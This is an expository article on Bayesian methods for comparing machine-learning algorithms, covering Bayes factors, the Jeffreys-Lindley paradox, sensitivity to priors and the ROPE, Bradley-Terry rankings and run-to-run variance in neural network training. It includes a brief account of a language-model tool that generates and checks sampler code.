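The hierarchical classifier test takes three minutes, which is typical of small models. Simulation-based calibration takes much longer because it refits the model to every simulated dataset. At three minutes per fit, 999 rounds would take about 50 hours. Helzner used faster models, but the calibration runs still made the full analysis an overnight job on eight cores. An analyst would normally calibrate once per model, not once per pair of classifiers, although a calibration run strictly applies only to the experimental design it simulates.

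Much larger models can also be practical to fit. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used Stan and a sample of 5.1 million pages to estimate how much of the web contains AI-generated text. Whether each page was written by people or with AI is unknown. They summed over the two possibilities in the likelihood, which removed 5.1 million discrete unknowns and left only continuous ones, as HMC requires. Pages with the same characteristics and detector results then contribute identical terms, so the program evaluates about 50,000 terms instead of 5 million. The fit ran on four processor cores with 64 GB of memory.

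The sampler still took an average of 431 leapfrog steps per iteration, or more than 860,000 steps for the 2,000 draws that each chain kept. Without the grouping, each step would have involved about 100 times as many terms. Visokay and colleagues fitted the main model and 16 variants. None had a divergence and the largest R-hat was 1.011, but the lowest tail ESS fell to 215 in one variant and 164 in another. The low values affected estimates for non-English pages in the early years, and the conclusions depend little on those estimates.

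### The price in skill, and AI systems that write samplers

The decisions in these studies are harder to automate than the computing. An analyst had to recognise that a model needed the non-centred form, that five million unknowns could be summed out, and that a high R-hat on one parameter did not affect another. This work grows with the number of fits. Gardner and Brooks's comparison of 96 dropout models involved 4,560 runs of the hierarchical test with about 100 unknowns each, or about 460,000 R-hat values in total. That is too many to inspect one by one, so the analyst needs automatic rules for which warnings to act on.

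*AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) uses a language model for part of this work. The user describes a Bayesian model in ordinary language and confirms the formulas the system derives. The language model then assembles a sampler from ready-made components such as NUTS, so it does not have to program the difficult algorithms itself. The system compiles the code, runs more than 20 checks for common programming errors, and tests the sampler on simulated data to compute R-hat and ESS. If a check fails, the language model revises the code and tries again, up to five times.

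Using Claude Opus 4.7 as its language model, AI4BayesCode produced samplers that passed its checks for all 136 models in a benchmark, usually within 30 minutes. Where an established program for the same model existed, Zou and colleagues ran both on 100 simulated datasets and computed R-hat between the two chains. In 135 of the 136 models, the median of the largest R-hat was at most 1.01. When they switched off the automatic checks while AI4BayesCode wrote 80 samplers for 16 models, only 28 of the samplers later passed.

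The effect on computing time is less clear. The generated samplers usually ran faster than the established ones but had a lower ESS. The relevant measure is effective draws per second, and a sampler that runs twice as fast but delivers half the ESS produces no more of them. Zou and colleagues say they chose reliability over efficiency, and that their samplers are still slower than Stan in some settings.

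AI4BayesCode also reduces the skill needed to compare learning methods by less than the benchmark suggests. Stan programs already existed for 126 of the 136 models, and packages already let users run the hierarchical classifier test without writing its code. AI4BayesCode would help most with a new model, for example one that covers many classifiers at once. Zou and colleagues warn that errors can survive all their checks, and advise users to confirm important results in an established system, which adds back some of the work saved. They also report that the system cannot reliably tell a programming error from a model whose unknowns the data do not determine. Both produce poor diagnostics, but a programming error calls for corrected code, while undetermined unknowns call for more data, a simpler model or a stronger prior.

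## How priors and equivalence limits change the verdict

When Markov chains converge, their draws represent the posterior of the model the analyst specified, but another analyst might have chosen different priors or ROPE limits. To see how much these choices matter, suppose a new method scores 2 percentage points higher than an old one, with a standard error of 1 point. The gain is two standard errors from zero ($z = 2$), so the two-sided p-value is about 0.046.

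### The odds for no difference

The Bayesian tests described so far estimate the size of a difference. Another kind of Bayesian test compares two hypotheses. Under $H_0$, the true difference $\theta$ is exactly zero. Under $H_1$, it has some other value, and a prior describes which values are plausible. The Bayes factor is the ratio of how well the two hypotheses predicted the data:

$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \theta = 0)}{\int p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid H_1)\, d\theta}.$$

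Multiplying the prior odds of $H_0$ by the Bayes factor gives its posterior odds. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (Robert, 2022) explains that the denominator of the Bayes factor is the likelihood averaged over the prior. If the prior covers many parameter values that make the data unlikely, they lower this average.

Suppose the prior under $H_1$ is a normal distribution with its centre at zero and a standard deviation, or width, of $\tau$. With a standard error of $s$, the Bayes factor is

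$$BF_{01} = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\tau^2}{s^2}}\; \exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\right).$$

The table applies this formula to the two-point gain. The last two columns assume that $H_1$ is true.

| Prior width (points) | Bayes factor for no difference | Posterior mean of the gain (points) | Probability that the new method is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.98 | 0.98 |
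| 50 | 6.8 | 2.00 | 0.98 |

With even prior odds, the probability of no difference is 0.31, 0.58 or 0.87, depending on the width of the prior. The estimated gain hardly changes once the prior is wide. A common verbal scale, which *Making 'null effects' informative* recommends to beginners, classes Bayes factors between 1 and 3 as "anecdotal" evidence. On that scale, the first prior gives anecdotal evidence for a difference and the second gives anecdotal evidence against one. Even the most favourable width for the new method, about 1.7 points, gives odds of only 2.2 to 1 that a difference exists, so a p-value of 0.046 is weak evidence against this kind of null hypothesis.

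The Bayes factor also equals the height of the posterior at zero divided by the height of the prior at zero, with both curves taken under $H_1$. Widening the prior from 10 to 50 points leaves the posterior's height at zero almost unchanged, at 0.055 and 0.054. But the prior's height there falls from 0.040 to 0.008, because the same total probability is spread over a range five times as wide. The Bayes factor therefore grows about fivefold, while the estimate, which depends only on the posterior, barely changes.

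### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

A larger dataset has the same effect as a wider prior, because the Bayes factor depends on the ratio of $\tau$ to $s$. With the prior width still at 10 points, collecting 100 times as many independent results reduces the standard error to 0.1 points. A gain of 0.2 points then has the same $z$ and p-value as before, so the significance test still rejects the null hypothesis, but the Bayes factor for no difference is 13.5, which clearly favours the null.

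This conflict is the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox. The statistician Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957, but *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) traces it through 16 articles and two books that Harold Jeffreys published from 1935 onwards. Jeffreys thought the Bayes factor was right. A prior with a width of 10 points predicts a gain or loss of several points, so a gain of 0.2 is much closer to what $H_0$ predicts. The p-value does not measure how poorly the alternative predicted the result.

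So the number of standard errors needed to reject $H_0$ should grow with the amount of data. In this example, the Bayes factor is 1 at $z = 2.2$ when the standard error is 1 point, and at $z = 3.0$ when it is 0.1 points. Wagenmakers and Ly point out that frequentists can get a similar result by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates instead of fixing the false-alarm rate at 0.05.

The paradox also has a version without p-values. On the larger dataset, a Bayesian can believe that there is probably no difference between the methods and also that, if there is one, the new method is better with probability 0.98. These beliefs are consistent because the second assumes that a difference exists.

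*Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) proposes replacing the exact null value with a range of acceptable values. This removes the conflict on the larger dataset, because a gain of 0.2 points lies well inside a range of plus or minus one point, and a frequentist test of that range would not reject it either. But a Bayes factor for the range still depends on the prior. For the original two-point gain, with a single normal prior over all differences, the Bayes factor is 0.5, 2.2 or 11.5 when the prior's width is 2, 10 or 50 points. The posterior probability of the range varies much less, at 0.25, 0.16 and 0.16. The range therefore helps most when the analyst reports its posterior probability, as the ROPE tests do.

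### The case for Bayes factors

Defenders of Bayes factors consider the dependence on the prior necessary. If we judged $H_1$ by its best-fitting value, $H_0$ could never win, because that value always predicts the data at least as well as zero does. Here the best-fitting value is a gain of two points, and $H_1$ would beat $H_0$ by 7.4 to 1. Averaging over the prior corrects for choosing the value after seeing the data. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) calls this correction the "Ockham factor", since it penalises a hypothesis for being vague. Wagenmakers and Ly add that if people may call the prior too wide after a disappointing result, they can protect $H_1$ from all contrary evidence.

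A Bayes factor can support the null hypothesis, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to reject it. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* distinguishes evidence of absence, when the Bayes factor clearly favours $H_0$, from absence of evidence, when it is near 1. Mulder and van Aert (2025) note in *Bayes factor hypothesis testing in meta-analyses* that the Bayes factor converges on the true hypothesis as data accumulate. A test at the 0.05 level still rejects a true null hypothesis 5% of the time, however much data there is.

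These advantages matter when the null hypothesis could be exactly or almost exactly true. Cousins writes that particle physicists often believe their null hypotheses hold to a much greater precision than they can measure. A comparable case in machine learning would be a faster implementation that should compute the same function as the old one. Exact equality is hard to believe for two different algorithms. Benavoli and colleagues usually prefer estimation in machine learning because it gives the analyst more information. Robert also leans towards estimation, and objects that the verbal scales ignore the model, the sample size and the prior.

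An analyst who wants a Bayes factor has to justify the width of the prior. One option Mulder and van Aert suggest is to derive it from effects in earlier research. The 54 measured differences between naive Bayes and AODE have a root mean square of about 3.8 points, and a prior of that width would give our two-point gain a Bayes factor of 0.6. This width is somewhat too large, because noise inflates measured differences, and another pair of classifiers would suggest a different one. The flat prior of the correlated t-test is unsuitable because, as the normal prior widens towards a flat one, the support for $H_0$ grows without limit, whatever finite gain the experiment found.

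### Where estimates depend on the prior too

A wide prior has little effect on an estimate when the data are precise, but results from only a few datasets or training runs may be imprecise. If the standard error of the two-point gain were 3 points instead of 1, the posterior mean would be 0.6 points with a prior width of 2 and 1.8 points with a width of 10. The pseudo-observation in the signed-rank test also matters more with ten datasets than with 54.

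Scale parameters are harder to estimate than averages. In a hierarchical model, each dataset supplies only one noisy value for estimating the spread $\sigma_0$ of the true differences. If the population is normal and the priors on its centre and on $\sigma_0$ are flat, the posterior with $q$ datasets falls off as $1/\sigma_0^{\,q-1}$ for large $\sigma_0$. With $q = 2$, a spread between 10 and 100 points is about as probable as one between 100 and 1,000, so the result depends on where the analyst cuts off the prior. With $q = 10$, the tail is negligible. Corani and colleagues could therefore change their upper limits tenfold without changing the posterior, although their model remained sensitive to the prior on the degrees of freedom.

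The choice of prior also matters more when scores are near 0% or 100%. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues describe three beta distributions as priors for a system's accuracy. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, Beta(½, ½) favours the extremes, and Beta(2, 2) makes them less probable. If a system answers 12 of 20 questions correctly, the posterior means under these priors are 59.1%, 59.5% and 58.3%, in that order. If it answers all 20 correctly, they are 95.5%, 97.6% and 91.7%, so the estimated error rate varies by a factor of more than three.

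### Checking a prior

A prior predictive check tests whether the prior implies believable experiments. The analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data with it, and repeats this many times. Suppose the old method in our example scores 70%. With a prior width of 50 points, more than a third of the simulated experiments would put the new method above 100% or below 0%, which rules out that width before anyone looks at the results. A width of 10 points produces an impossible score only about once in 700 simulations, but 5% of its simulated gaps still exceed 20 points. Whether that is believable depends on how similar the methods are.

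The analyst can refit the model under other reasonable priors and report how the conclusions change. For Bayes factors, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues recommend reporting a test for each prior when several seem equally suitable. They also suggest using a small part of the data to form the prior and the rest for the test. Robert criticizes such splits because different ways of dividing the data give different answers.

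Refitting a hierarchical model means running the Markov chains again, but an analyst can test small changes to the prior or likelihood by reweighting the existing draws. *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) describes a systematic way to make these changes by raising the prior or the likelihood to a power $\alpha$ close to 1. A normal prior with variance $\tau^2$ becomes a normal prior with variance $\tau^2/\alpha$. Raising the likelihood to the power 1.25 is roughly like having 25% more data. When the prior changes, each draw gets a weight of $p(\theta)^{\alpha-1}$.

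In the invented comparison with a prior width of 2 points, raising the prior to powers of 0.8 and 1.25 moves the posterior mean from 1.60 to 1.67 and 1.52, respectively. With a width of 10, the mean stays at 1.98. The second estimate is therefore insensitive to small changes in the prior's strength, but it could still be sensitive to other changes, as *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* notes. Power-scaling cannot detect sensitivity to uniform priors, because a constant raised to any power is still a constant. The hierarchical classifier test uses uniform priors for most of its top-level parameters, so checking how their bounds affect the result requires refitting the model.

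### The ROPE is a choice of the same kind

More data usually reduce a prior's influence on an estimate, but they don't remove the ROPE's influence on the verdict. Even if we knew the true difference exactly, we would still have to decide whether it was large enough to matter.

On the anneal dataset, the posterior probability that AODE is practically better than naive Bayes is 0.954 with the usual ROPE of plus or minus one point. It rises to 0.995 with a half-width of 0.5 points and falls to 0.46 with a half-width of 2. Under the 0.95 rule, AODE wins at half-widths of 0.5 and 1, but there is no decision at 2. In the invented comparison with a prior width of 10 points, ROPE half-widths of 0.5, 1 and 2 points give probabilities of 0.93, 0.84 and 0.49. With the ROPE half-width fixed at one point, widening the prior from 2 to 50 points raises the probability only from 0.75 to 0.84.

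Analysts can report the ROPE half-widths at which the verdict changes. On anneal, under the 0.95 rule, AODE wins for any half-width up to about 1.02 points, and the classifiers count as equivalent for any half-width above about 2.85. These two figures are the ends of the 90% credible interval for AODE's lead, so readers can use that interval to apply their own ROPE.

The best reason for choosing a particular ROPE width is usually a practical cost. If a classifier handles 10,000 cases a day, each error costs two dollars, and the new method would add 100 dollars a day in computing, then one point of accuracy prevents 100 errors, worth 200 dollars. The new method therefore has to gain at least half a point to pay for itself. Researchers can do this calculation before the experiment, and it may produce a lopsided ROPE because keeping the old method costs nothing extra. The variation between training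 runs is a poor basis for the width because it affects how small a difference the experiment can detect, and a difference too small to detect may still be worth having.

The value of one point of accuracy can also depend on the starting accuracy. Going from 60% to 61% removes one error in 40, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. If a task takes 50 independent steps and fails at the first error, 98% accuracy per step gives a success rate of 36%, and 99% gives 61%. But if each error costs a fixed amount of money, both improvements save the same amount. An analyst who cares about relative improvement could set the ROPE at, for example, 5% of the error rate, which is 2 points at 60% accuracy and 0.1 points at 98%.

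Benavoli and colleagues apply the same region of practical equivalence (ROPE) to datasets with very different accuracies. The accuracies they report are mostly around 50% on the cmc dataset, but naive Bayes averages about 96% on anneal. With a ROPE of two percentage points, removing about half of its errors on anneal would count as practically no improvement.

### What language researchers knew, and the advice they got

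Sadeqi Azer and colleagues sent their survey to about 450 language-processing researchers, and 55 replied. Most had heard of Bayesian hypothesis testing but did not know the definition of a Bayes factor. Even fewer knew the highest-density interval, a credible interval made up of the most probable values. If an abstract said that one system "significantly improves" on another, 82% expected a hypothesis test behind the claim and 57% expected a notable improvement. About 35% expected a test of practical significance, which the usual tests do not provide.

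The evidence that these researchers misread p-values is weaker than it looks. For a question about what $p > 0.05$ means, the correct answer in the printed key is a probability of *less* than 1 in 20 that chance alone would produce such an improvement. More respondents chose greater than 1 in 20, which is closer to the truth. A second question is better evidence of misreading. When asked about a result significant at the 0.01 level, respondents most often chose the statement that the better classifier would win again with 99% probability, which does not follow. The response rate was 12%, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole field.

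Sadeqi Azer and colleagues mainly advise choosing the hypothesis first and then a method that can assess it. They do not recommend one method for everyone. Users of Bayesian methods should explain why they chose them, state and justify the model and its priors, and publish convergence plots. They should also say whether the highest-density interval lies inside the ROPE, outside it or across its edge. Anyone who cannot justify a prior for a Bayes factor should report a posterior interval instead.

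Their own example shows that the decision rule also matters. About 97% of the posterior for the BERT system's lead lies above one point, so the data support a lead of more than one point with 95% probability. They concluded otherwise because the 95% interval started at 0.94 points, just inside a ROPE of one point. The interval rule is stricter because it leaves 2.5% of the posterior in each tail, whereas the rule of Benavoli and colleagues allows 5% in total outside the winning region.

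### The charge of subjectivity

Critics of Bayesian tests object that analysts with different priors can reach different verdicts from the same data. Mulder and van Aert reply that frequentists make such choices too. An equivalence test needs a smallest difference of interest, and a power calculation needs a plausible effect size. The 0.05 threshold is a convention, and the likelihood, which both schools use, also rests on assumptions. The verdict on anneal, for example, depends on a heuristic value for the correlation between folds. The BERT analysis treated the two systems' scores as independent, although both systems had answered the same questions. If the correlation between their right and wrong answers were 0.5, the standard error would fall from about 1.3 points to 0.9. With 2,376 questions, that change would matter far more than any of the usual priors on accuracy.

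The reply is fair, but data can check some of these choices better than others. Data can expose a bad likelihood, for example through a posterior predictive check, and can outweigh a mild prior on an estimate. But they can't determine how large a difference is worth having, and they do little to settle the prior width for a Bayes factor, because one comparison involves only one true difference. An analyst who chose the width after seeing our two-point gain could report odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a difference or 7 to 1 against it. Fixing the prior, the ROPE and the decision rule before the experiment prevents this. Publishing the individual scores lets readers who disagree with those choices repeat the analysis with their own.

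## Ranking many algorithms at once with a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model

The tests described so far compare two methods at a time, but many studies compare ten or more. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the tests were independent, testing every pair at the 0.05 level would give at least one false positive with probability $1 - 0.95^{45} \approx 0.90$.

Frequentists usually respond by making each test stricter. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 45 p-values would have to fall below 0.0011. This caps the chance of any false positive at 5%, but it also makes real differences harder to detect. The correction also depends on which comparisons the analyst meant to make. Someone who only wants to compare a new algorithm with nine others divides by nine, for a threshold of 0.0056. A p-value of 0.003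 is significant in that study but not in one that ranks all ten algorithms, even if both use the same data.

### Partial pooling in place of correction

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that analysts can replace the correction with a hierarchical model that covers all the groups. Partial pooling pulls the estimates together faster than it narrows their uncertainty, so fewer differences stand out. Suppose the true group means have variance $\sigma_\theta^2$ and each measured mean has error variance $\sigma_{\bar y}^2$. A difference that lies $z$ standard errors from zero in a separate comparison then has a posterior z-score of

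$$z_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_{\bar y}^2/\sigma_\theta^2}}.$$

If the noise is twice the true spread, a z-score of 2.5 shrinks to 1.1. If the true spread is five times the noise, it shrinks only to 2.45. Bonferroni would apply the same correction in both cases.

Gelman and colleagues tested this in a simulation based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects differed little and the measurements were noisy. Separate comparisons found at least one significant difference among the 28 pairs in 47% of the runs, compared with 5% for the hierarchical model. Only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign with separate comparisons, compared with 89% with the hierarchical model. However, the hierarchical model found significant differences in only 0.5% of the pairs, compared with 7% for separate comparisons.

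This approach depends on a suitable model, and the blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states that its calculations assume a correct prior and data model. Pooling also doesn't guarantee a set rate of false rejections, so an analyst who has to cap that rate needs more than a hierarchical model. In *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019) simulated 2,016 kinds of dataset in which some groups had exactly equal means. In about 73% of them, the hierarchical model's chance of at least one false rejection exceeded 5%, mostly where pooling was weak, though its error rate was never higher than that of a model without pooling. Gelman and colleagues would reply that real groups never have exactly equal means, so the error that matters is claiming a difference with the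 wrong sign.

### Strengths estimated from wins

The hierarchical classifier test pools datasets but analyses each pair of algorithms separately. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, pools the algorithms instead. The method treats each dataset as a round of matches, in which the algorithm with the better score wins. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rank chess players and sports teams, gives each algorithm $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and sets

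$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}.$$

If $i$ and $j$ meet on $N_{ij}$ datasets and $i$ wins $W_{ij}$ times, the full model is

$$W_{ij} \sim Binomial\big(N_{ij},\, P(i \text{ beats } j)\big), \qquad \beta_i \sim N(0, \sigma), \qquad \sigma \sim LogNormal(0, 0.5).$$

The strengths are partially pooled because they share a normal distribution, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ has a prior with a median of 1. An algorithm that failed to run on a dataset has fewer matches, whereas rank tests have no agreed way to handle missing results.

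Suppose three algorithms compete on 15 datasets without ties.

| Algorithm | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| B | 5 | – | 10 | 15 |
| C | 3 | 5 | – | 8 |

Without a prior, the best-fitting values of $e^{\beta}$ for A, B and C are in the ratio 4:2:1, which matches the observed win shares exactly ($4/6 = 10/15$ for A over B, $2/3 = 10/15$ for B over C, and $4/5 = 12/15$ for A over C). With $\sigma$ fixed at 1 and the posterior approximated by a normal distribution, A has an average probability of 0.65 of beating B and 0.77 of beating C. Both are slightly below the observed shares of 0.67 and 0.80 because the prior pulls the strengths together.

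These are estimates of how often A will win on new datasets. The posterior probability that A would win more than half the time is 0.92 against B and 0.997 against C. Wainer's main rule is to call an algorithm better if this posterior probability is at least 0.95, so A counts as better than C, but the comparison of A with B is undecided.

In the full model $\sigma$ is unknown, and Wainer samples the posterior in Stan. Each of the four chains takes at most half a second on a laptop. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) instead uses Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which adds auxiliary variables so that a program can draw the strengths directly from known distributions.

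### Ties and two kinds of equivalence

The basic model doesn't allow ties, so the analyst has to convert them. Wainer gives half of the ties to each algorithm and rounds up, so a record of nine wins, eight losses and three ties becomes 11 to 10. Dropping the ties or counting each one as a full win for both algorithms fitted about equally well, but the second option turns one dataset into two matches, which makes the posterior narrower than the data justify. An extended model with a separate parameter for ties fitted much worse.

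Wainer places the ROPE on the probability that one algorithm beats the other, and calls the two practically equivalent if this probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55 with a posterior probability of at least 0.95. The same limits work for any score, even when prediction errors are in dollars on one dataset and quality points on another, so that averaging them would make no sense. Wainer admits that the limits are somewhat arbitrary.

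A second device, the local ROPE, decides whether a gain on one dataset is large enough to count as a win. With the same folds for both algorithms, the result is a tie if

$$|\bar{x}| \le d_{\min}\, s,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean difference across folds, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $d_{\min}$ is usually 0.4. On the cmc dataset, two gradient-boosting programs, LightGBM and XGBoost, had accuracies of 52.5% and 52.4%. The differences on the four folds were 1.6, −1.6, 2.2 and −1.9 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. Any mean difference below about 0.85 points would therefore be a tie.

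Despite its name, the local ROPE measures noise rather than practical importance. The 0.4 threshold comes from a power calculation that allows a 30% chance of each type of error and treats the folds as independent. For ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation, Wainer suggests 0.2, but those 100 correlated differences provide only about as much information as nine independent ones. On squash-unstored, AODE leads naive Bayes by about 0.36 standard deviations, which would count as a win at the 0.2 threshold even though the correlated t-test found no significant difference.

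### More verdicts than the frequentist tests

Wainer ran 16 classifiers with default settings on 132 datasets, and also drew smaller random collections from these results. The comparison included two frequentist procedures, Demšar's (the Friedman test followed by the Nemenyi test on average ranks) and pairwise Wilcoxon tests with corrected p-values. The table counts the pairs for which only one of the two methods detected a difference.

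| Algorithms × datasets | Pairs tested | Bradley-Terry but not Demšar | Demšar but not Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry but not Wilcoxon | Wilcoxon but not Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 20 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| 10 × 50 | 450 | 187 | 0 | 126 | 6 |
| 5 × 100 | 50 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 16 × 132 | 120 | 41 | 0 | 21 | 1 |

Wainer concludes that the Bayesian model is more powerful. But nobody knows which of these pairs truly differ, so some of the extra findings may be false. The Bayesian rule is also looser, corresponding to a two-sided test at the 0.10 level, while the frequentist procedures use 0.05 and then correct for the number of pairs.

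The model and Demšar's procedure produced the same complete ranking in only 13 of the 26 collections. If every algorithm runs on every dataset and there are no ties, strengths, total wins and average ranks all put the algorithms in the same order, so the disagreements must come mainly from the treatment of ties.

### Why extra algorithms make the model more certain

Wainer also compared the results for three algorithms when the model included only those three and when it included all 16. The estimated probabilities of winning hardly changed, but including more algorithms reduced the uncertainty about which was better, a result Wainer calls surprising. A frequentist correction has the opposite effect.

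In the small example, with a uniform prior, A's ten wins in 15 matches against B give a probability of 0.89 that A is stronger. Adding C raises this to 0.92, because A also did better than B against C. Such indirect evidence is useful, but the model overcounts it. The likelihood treats the three results on a dataset as independent, although they all come from one ordering of the algorithms. It even allows A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A on the same dataset.

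We can work out the effect for $t$ equally good algorithms that finish in random order on each of $N$ datasets. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior variance of the difference between two strengths is about $8/(tN)$. The variance of the estimate from one collection of datasets to another is actually

$$\frac{t+1}{3} \cdot \frac{8}{tN}.$$

For two algorithms the variances agree. For five, the posterior's standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.4, and for 16 by a factor of 2.4. Under the 0.95 rule, a researcher would declare a difference between two particular algorithms about 10% of the time if they were the only two, 24% of the time with five algorithms, and 49% with 16. These rates are not estimates of the errors in Wainer's experiments, because the prior lowers them somewhat and real algorithms are not all equally good. But they show that partial pooling cannot correct for a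 likelihood that counts the same evidence several times.

Findings of equivalence have the same problem. On the full collection, the model classified eight pairs as equivalent that Demšar's procedure had left undecided. If two algorithms had split 132 datasets evenly, their matches against each other would put only about 75% of the posterior between 0.45 and 0.55, so the rest of the certainty has to come from matches against other algorithms.

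### Checks of fit, priors and predictions

Posterior predictive checks revealed few problems with the model. On the full collection, 92% of the observed win counts fell inside the 90% intervals of the simulated ones, and results were better on the smaller collections. But checking each pair's win count cannot reveal that the pairs depend on one another. Wainer also tried seven priors on $\sigma$ from three families, and the fit hardly changed, though this does not fully rule out changes to verdicts near the 0.95 threshold.

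In a harder test, Wainer fitted the model to five algorithms on 20 datasets, then counted wins on ten new ones. Only 39% of the observed shares of wins fell within the model's 90% intervals, which Wainer interprets as overconfidence. The test exaggerates the problem, because the intervals describe long-run shares. Even if an algorithm's chance of winning is exactly 0.7, its share of wins in ten matches has a standard deviation of about 0.14, while the intervals typically extend only about 0.1 in either direction. The estimates were nearly unbiased on average.

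For readers who prefer to report the average, Wainer suggests calling an algorithm better if its mean probability of winning is above 0.70, and two algorithms equivalent if the mean is below 0.55. The equivalence threshold is risky because it ignores uncertainty. In a comparison on 20 datasets, XGBoost's mean probability of beating LightGBM was 0.51, so the two would count as equivalent, even though only 49% of the posterior lay inside the ROPE.

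### What a table of wins leaves out

Counting wins discards the size of each gain. An algorithm that wins by a tenth of a point on six datasets and loses by ten points on four would rank first. J48 and its grafted version differ by tiny but consistent amounts, so counting wins could make them look clearly different unless the analyst treats small gains as ties.

The model also places all algorithms on a single scale of strength and treats the datasets as exchangeable, so its predictions don't depend on the kind of dataset that comes next. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (Grishina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail, using Wainer's model to compare 14 recommendation algorithms on 89 datasets. SASRec, a neural network that uses the order of a person's past choices, came third overall, but first on the 20 datasets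 where order mattered most and tenth on the 20 where it mattered least. A user could not detect this variation from a narrow credible interval around SASRec's overall strength.

Grishina and colleagues therefore let each algorithm's strength depend on features of the dataset, such as its size and how much order matters. They fitted this extended model and the plain one to 59 datasets, then used each to predict the best algorithm for 30 others. The plain model was right 15% of the time and the extended model 24%. With 79 datasets for fitting, the figures were 24% and 28%. They also fitted the Plackett-Luce model, which assigns a probability to the whole ordering on each dataset and so doesn't treat pairwise comparisons within a dataset as independent. It gave similar rankings overall but differed more on datasets with long user histories.

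*Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* used Wainer's model to compare 28 ways of representing molecules on 25 datasets. The baseline was ECFP, a long-established method that counts small substructures. With the ROPE widened to between 0.35 and 0.65, one neural network, CheMeleon, was better than ECFP, nine other methods were practically equivalent to ECFP, and the rest were worse. This kind of equivalence is not transitive. The wider ROPE allows a gap in strength of up to 0.62, so if three algorithms have strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1, the middle one can be equivalent to both of the others while the first and last differ.

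The researchers first fitted the model to 53 variants of these methods, then refitted it to the best variant of each, because closely related variants produce correlated results, which would make the posterior overconfident. The refit changed one verdict, moving a method called Mol2vec from "equivalent" to ECFP to "worse", because the probability of equivalence fell from 0.953 to 0.906. They then compared CheMeleon with ECFP on 11 new datasets using the hierarchical correlated t-test, which accounts for the size of each gain, and found no definite advantage for either.

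## Neural networks with a handful of training runs: the practical objection

The comparisons described so far used dozens of datasets or a hundred cross-validation folds. Researchers who train large neural networks often have neither. A single training run can occupy expensive hardware for days, so each method may get five runs on one dataset, or only one run. The runs differ in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

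### How far a new seed moves the score

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the final loss of a 300-million-parameter language model over five runs. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied, so either source alone produces most of the variation. Fine-tuning can be much noisier. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 12.83 over five seeds on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, which is a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. Two single runs of the same method would therefore differ by about four points on average.

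A larger test set does little about this. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give the variance of the difference between two methods' average scores as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + v_A}{n_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2 + v_B}{n_B},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs, $v$ is the noise from a finite test set, and $n$ is the number of runs. The formula assumes a separate test sample for each run. More test examples shrink only $v$. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually quote.

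An experiment with one run per configuration can't measure the variation between runs. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, used single runs because repeats cost too much. It cites related work in which the validation loss had a standard deviation of at most 0.011 over four seeds. If an analyst borrowed that figure, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.016. With a flat prior, a gap of 0.026 would then give the method with the lower loss a 95% probability of being better. But the figure comes from models with 134 million parameters and may not hold for the study's larger models, which have 551 million.

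### Four summaries that disagree

Scores can also be badly skewed. *Deep Dominance* (Dror, Shlomov and Reichart, 2019) compared two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, on a program that labels each word with its part of speech. The comparison used 3,898 scores for Adam and 1,822 for RMSprop, from runs with different seeds and settings.

| Word accuracy | Adam | RMSprop |
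|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9224 | 0.9190 |
| Median | 0.9319 | 0.9349 |
| Minimum | 0.1746 | 0.1420 |
| Maximum | 0.9556 | 0.9573 |

Adam has the higher mean and minimum scores, while RMSprop has the higher median and maximum. Most runs score around 93%, but a few fail badly and lower the means. A researcher who can repeat a failed run has reason to choose RMSprop, and one who gets a single attempt may prefer Adam.

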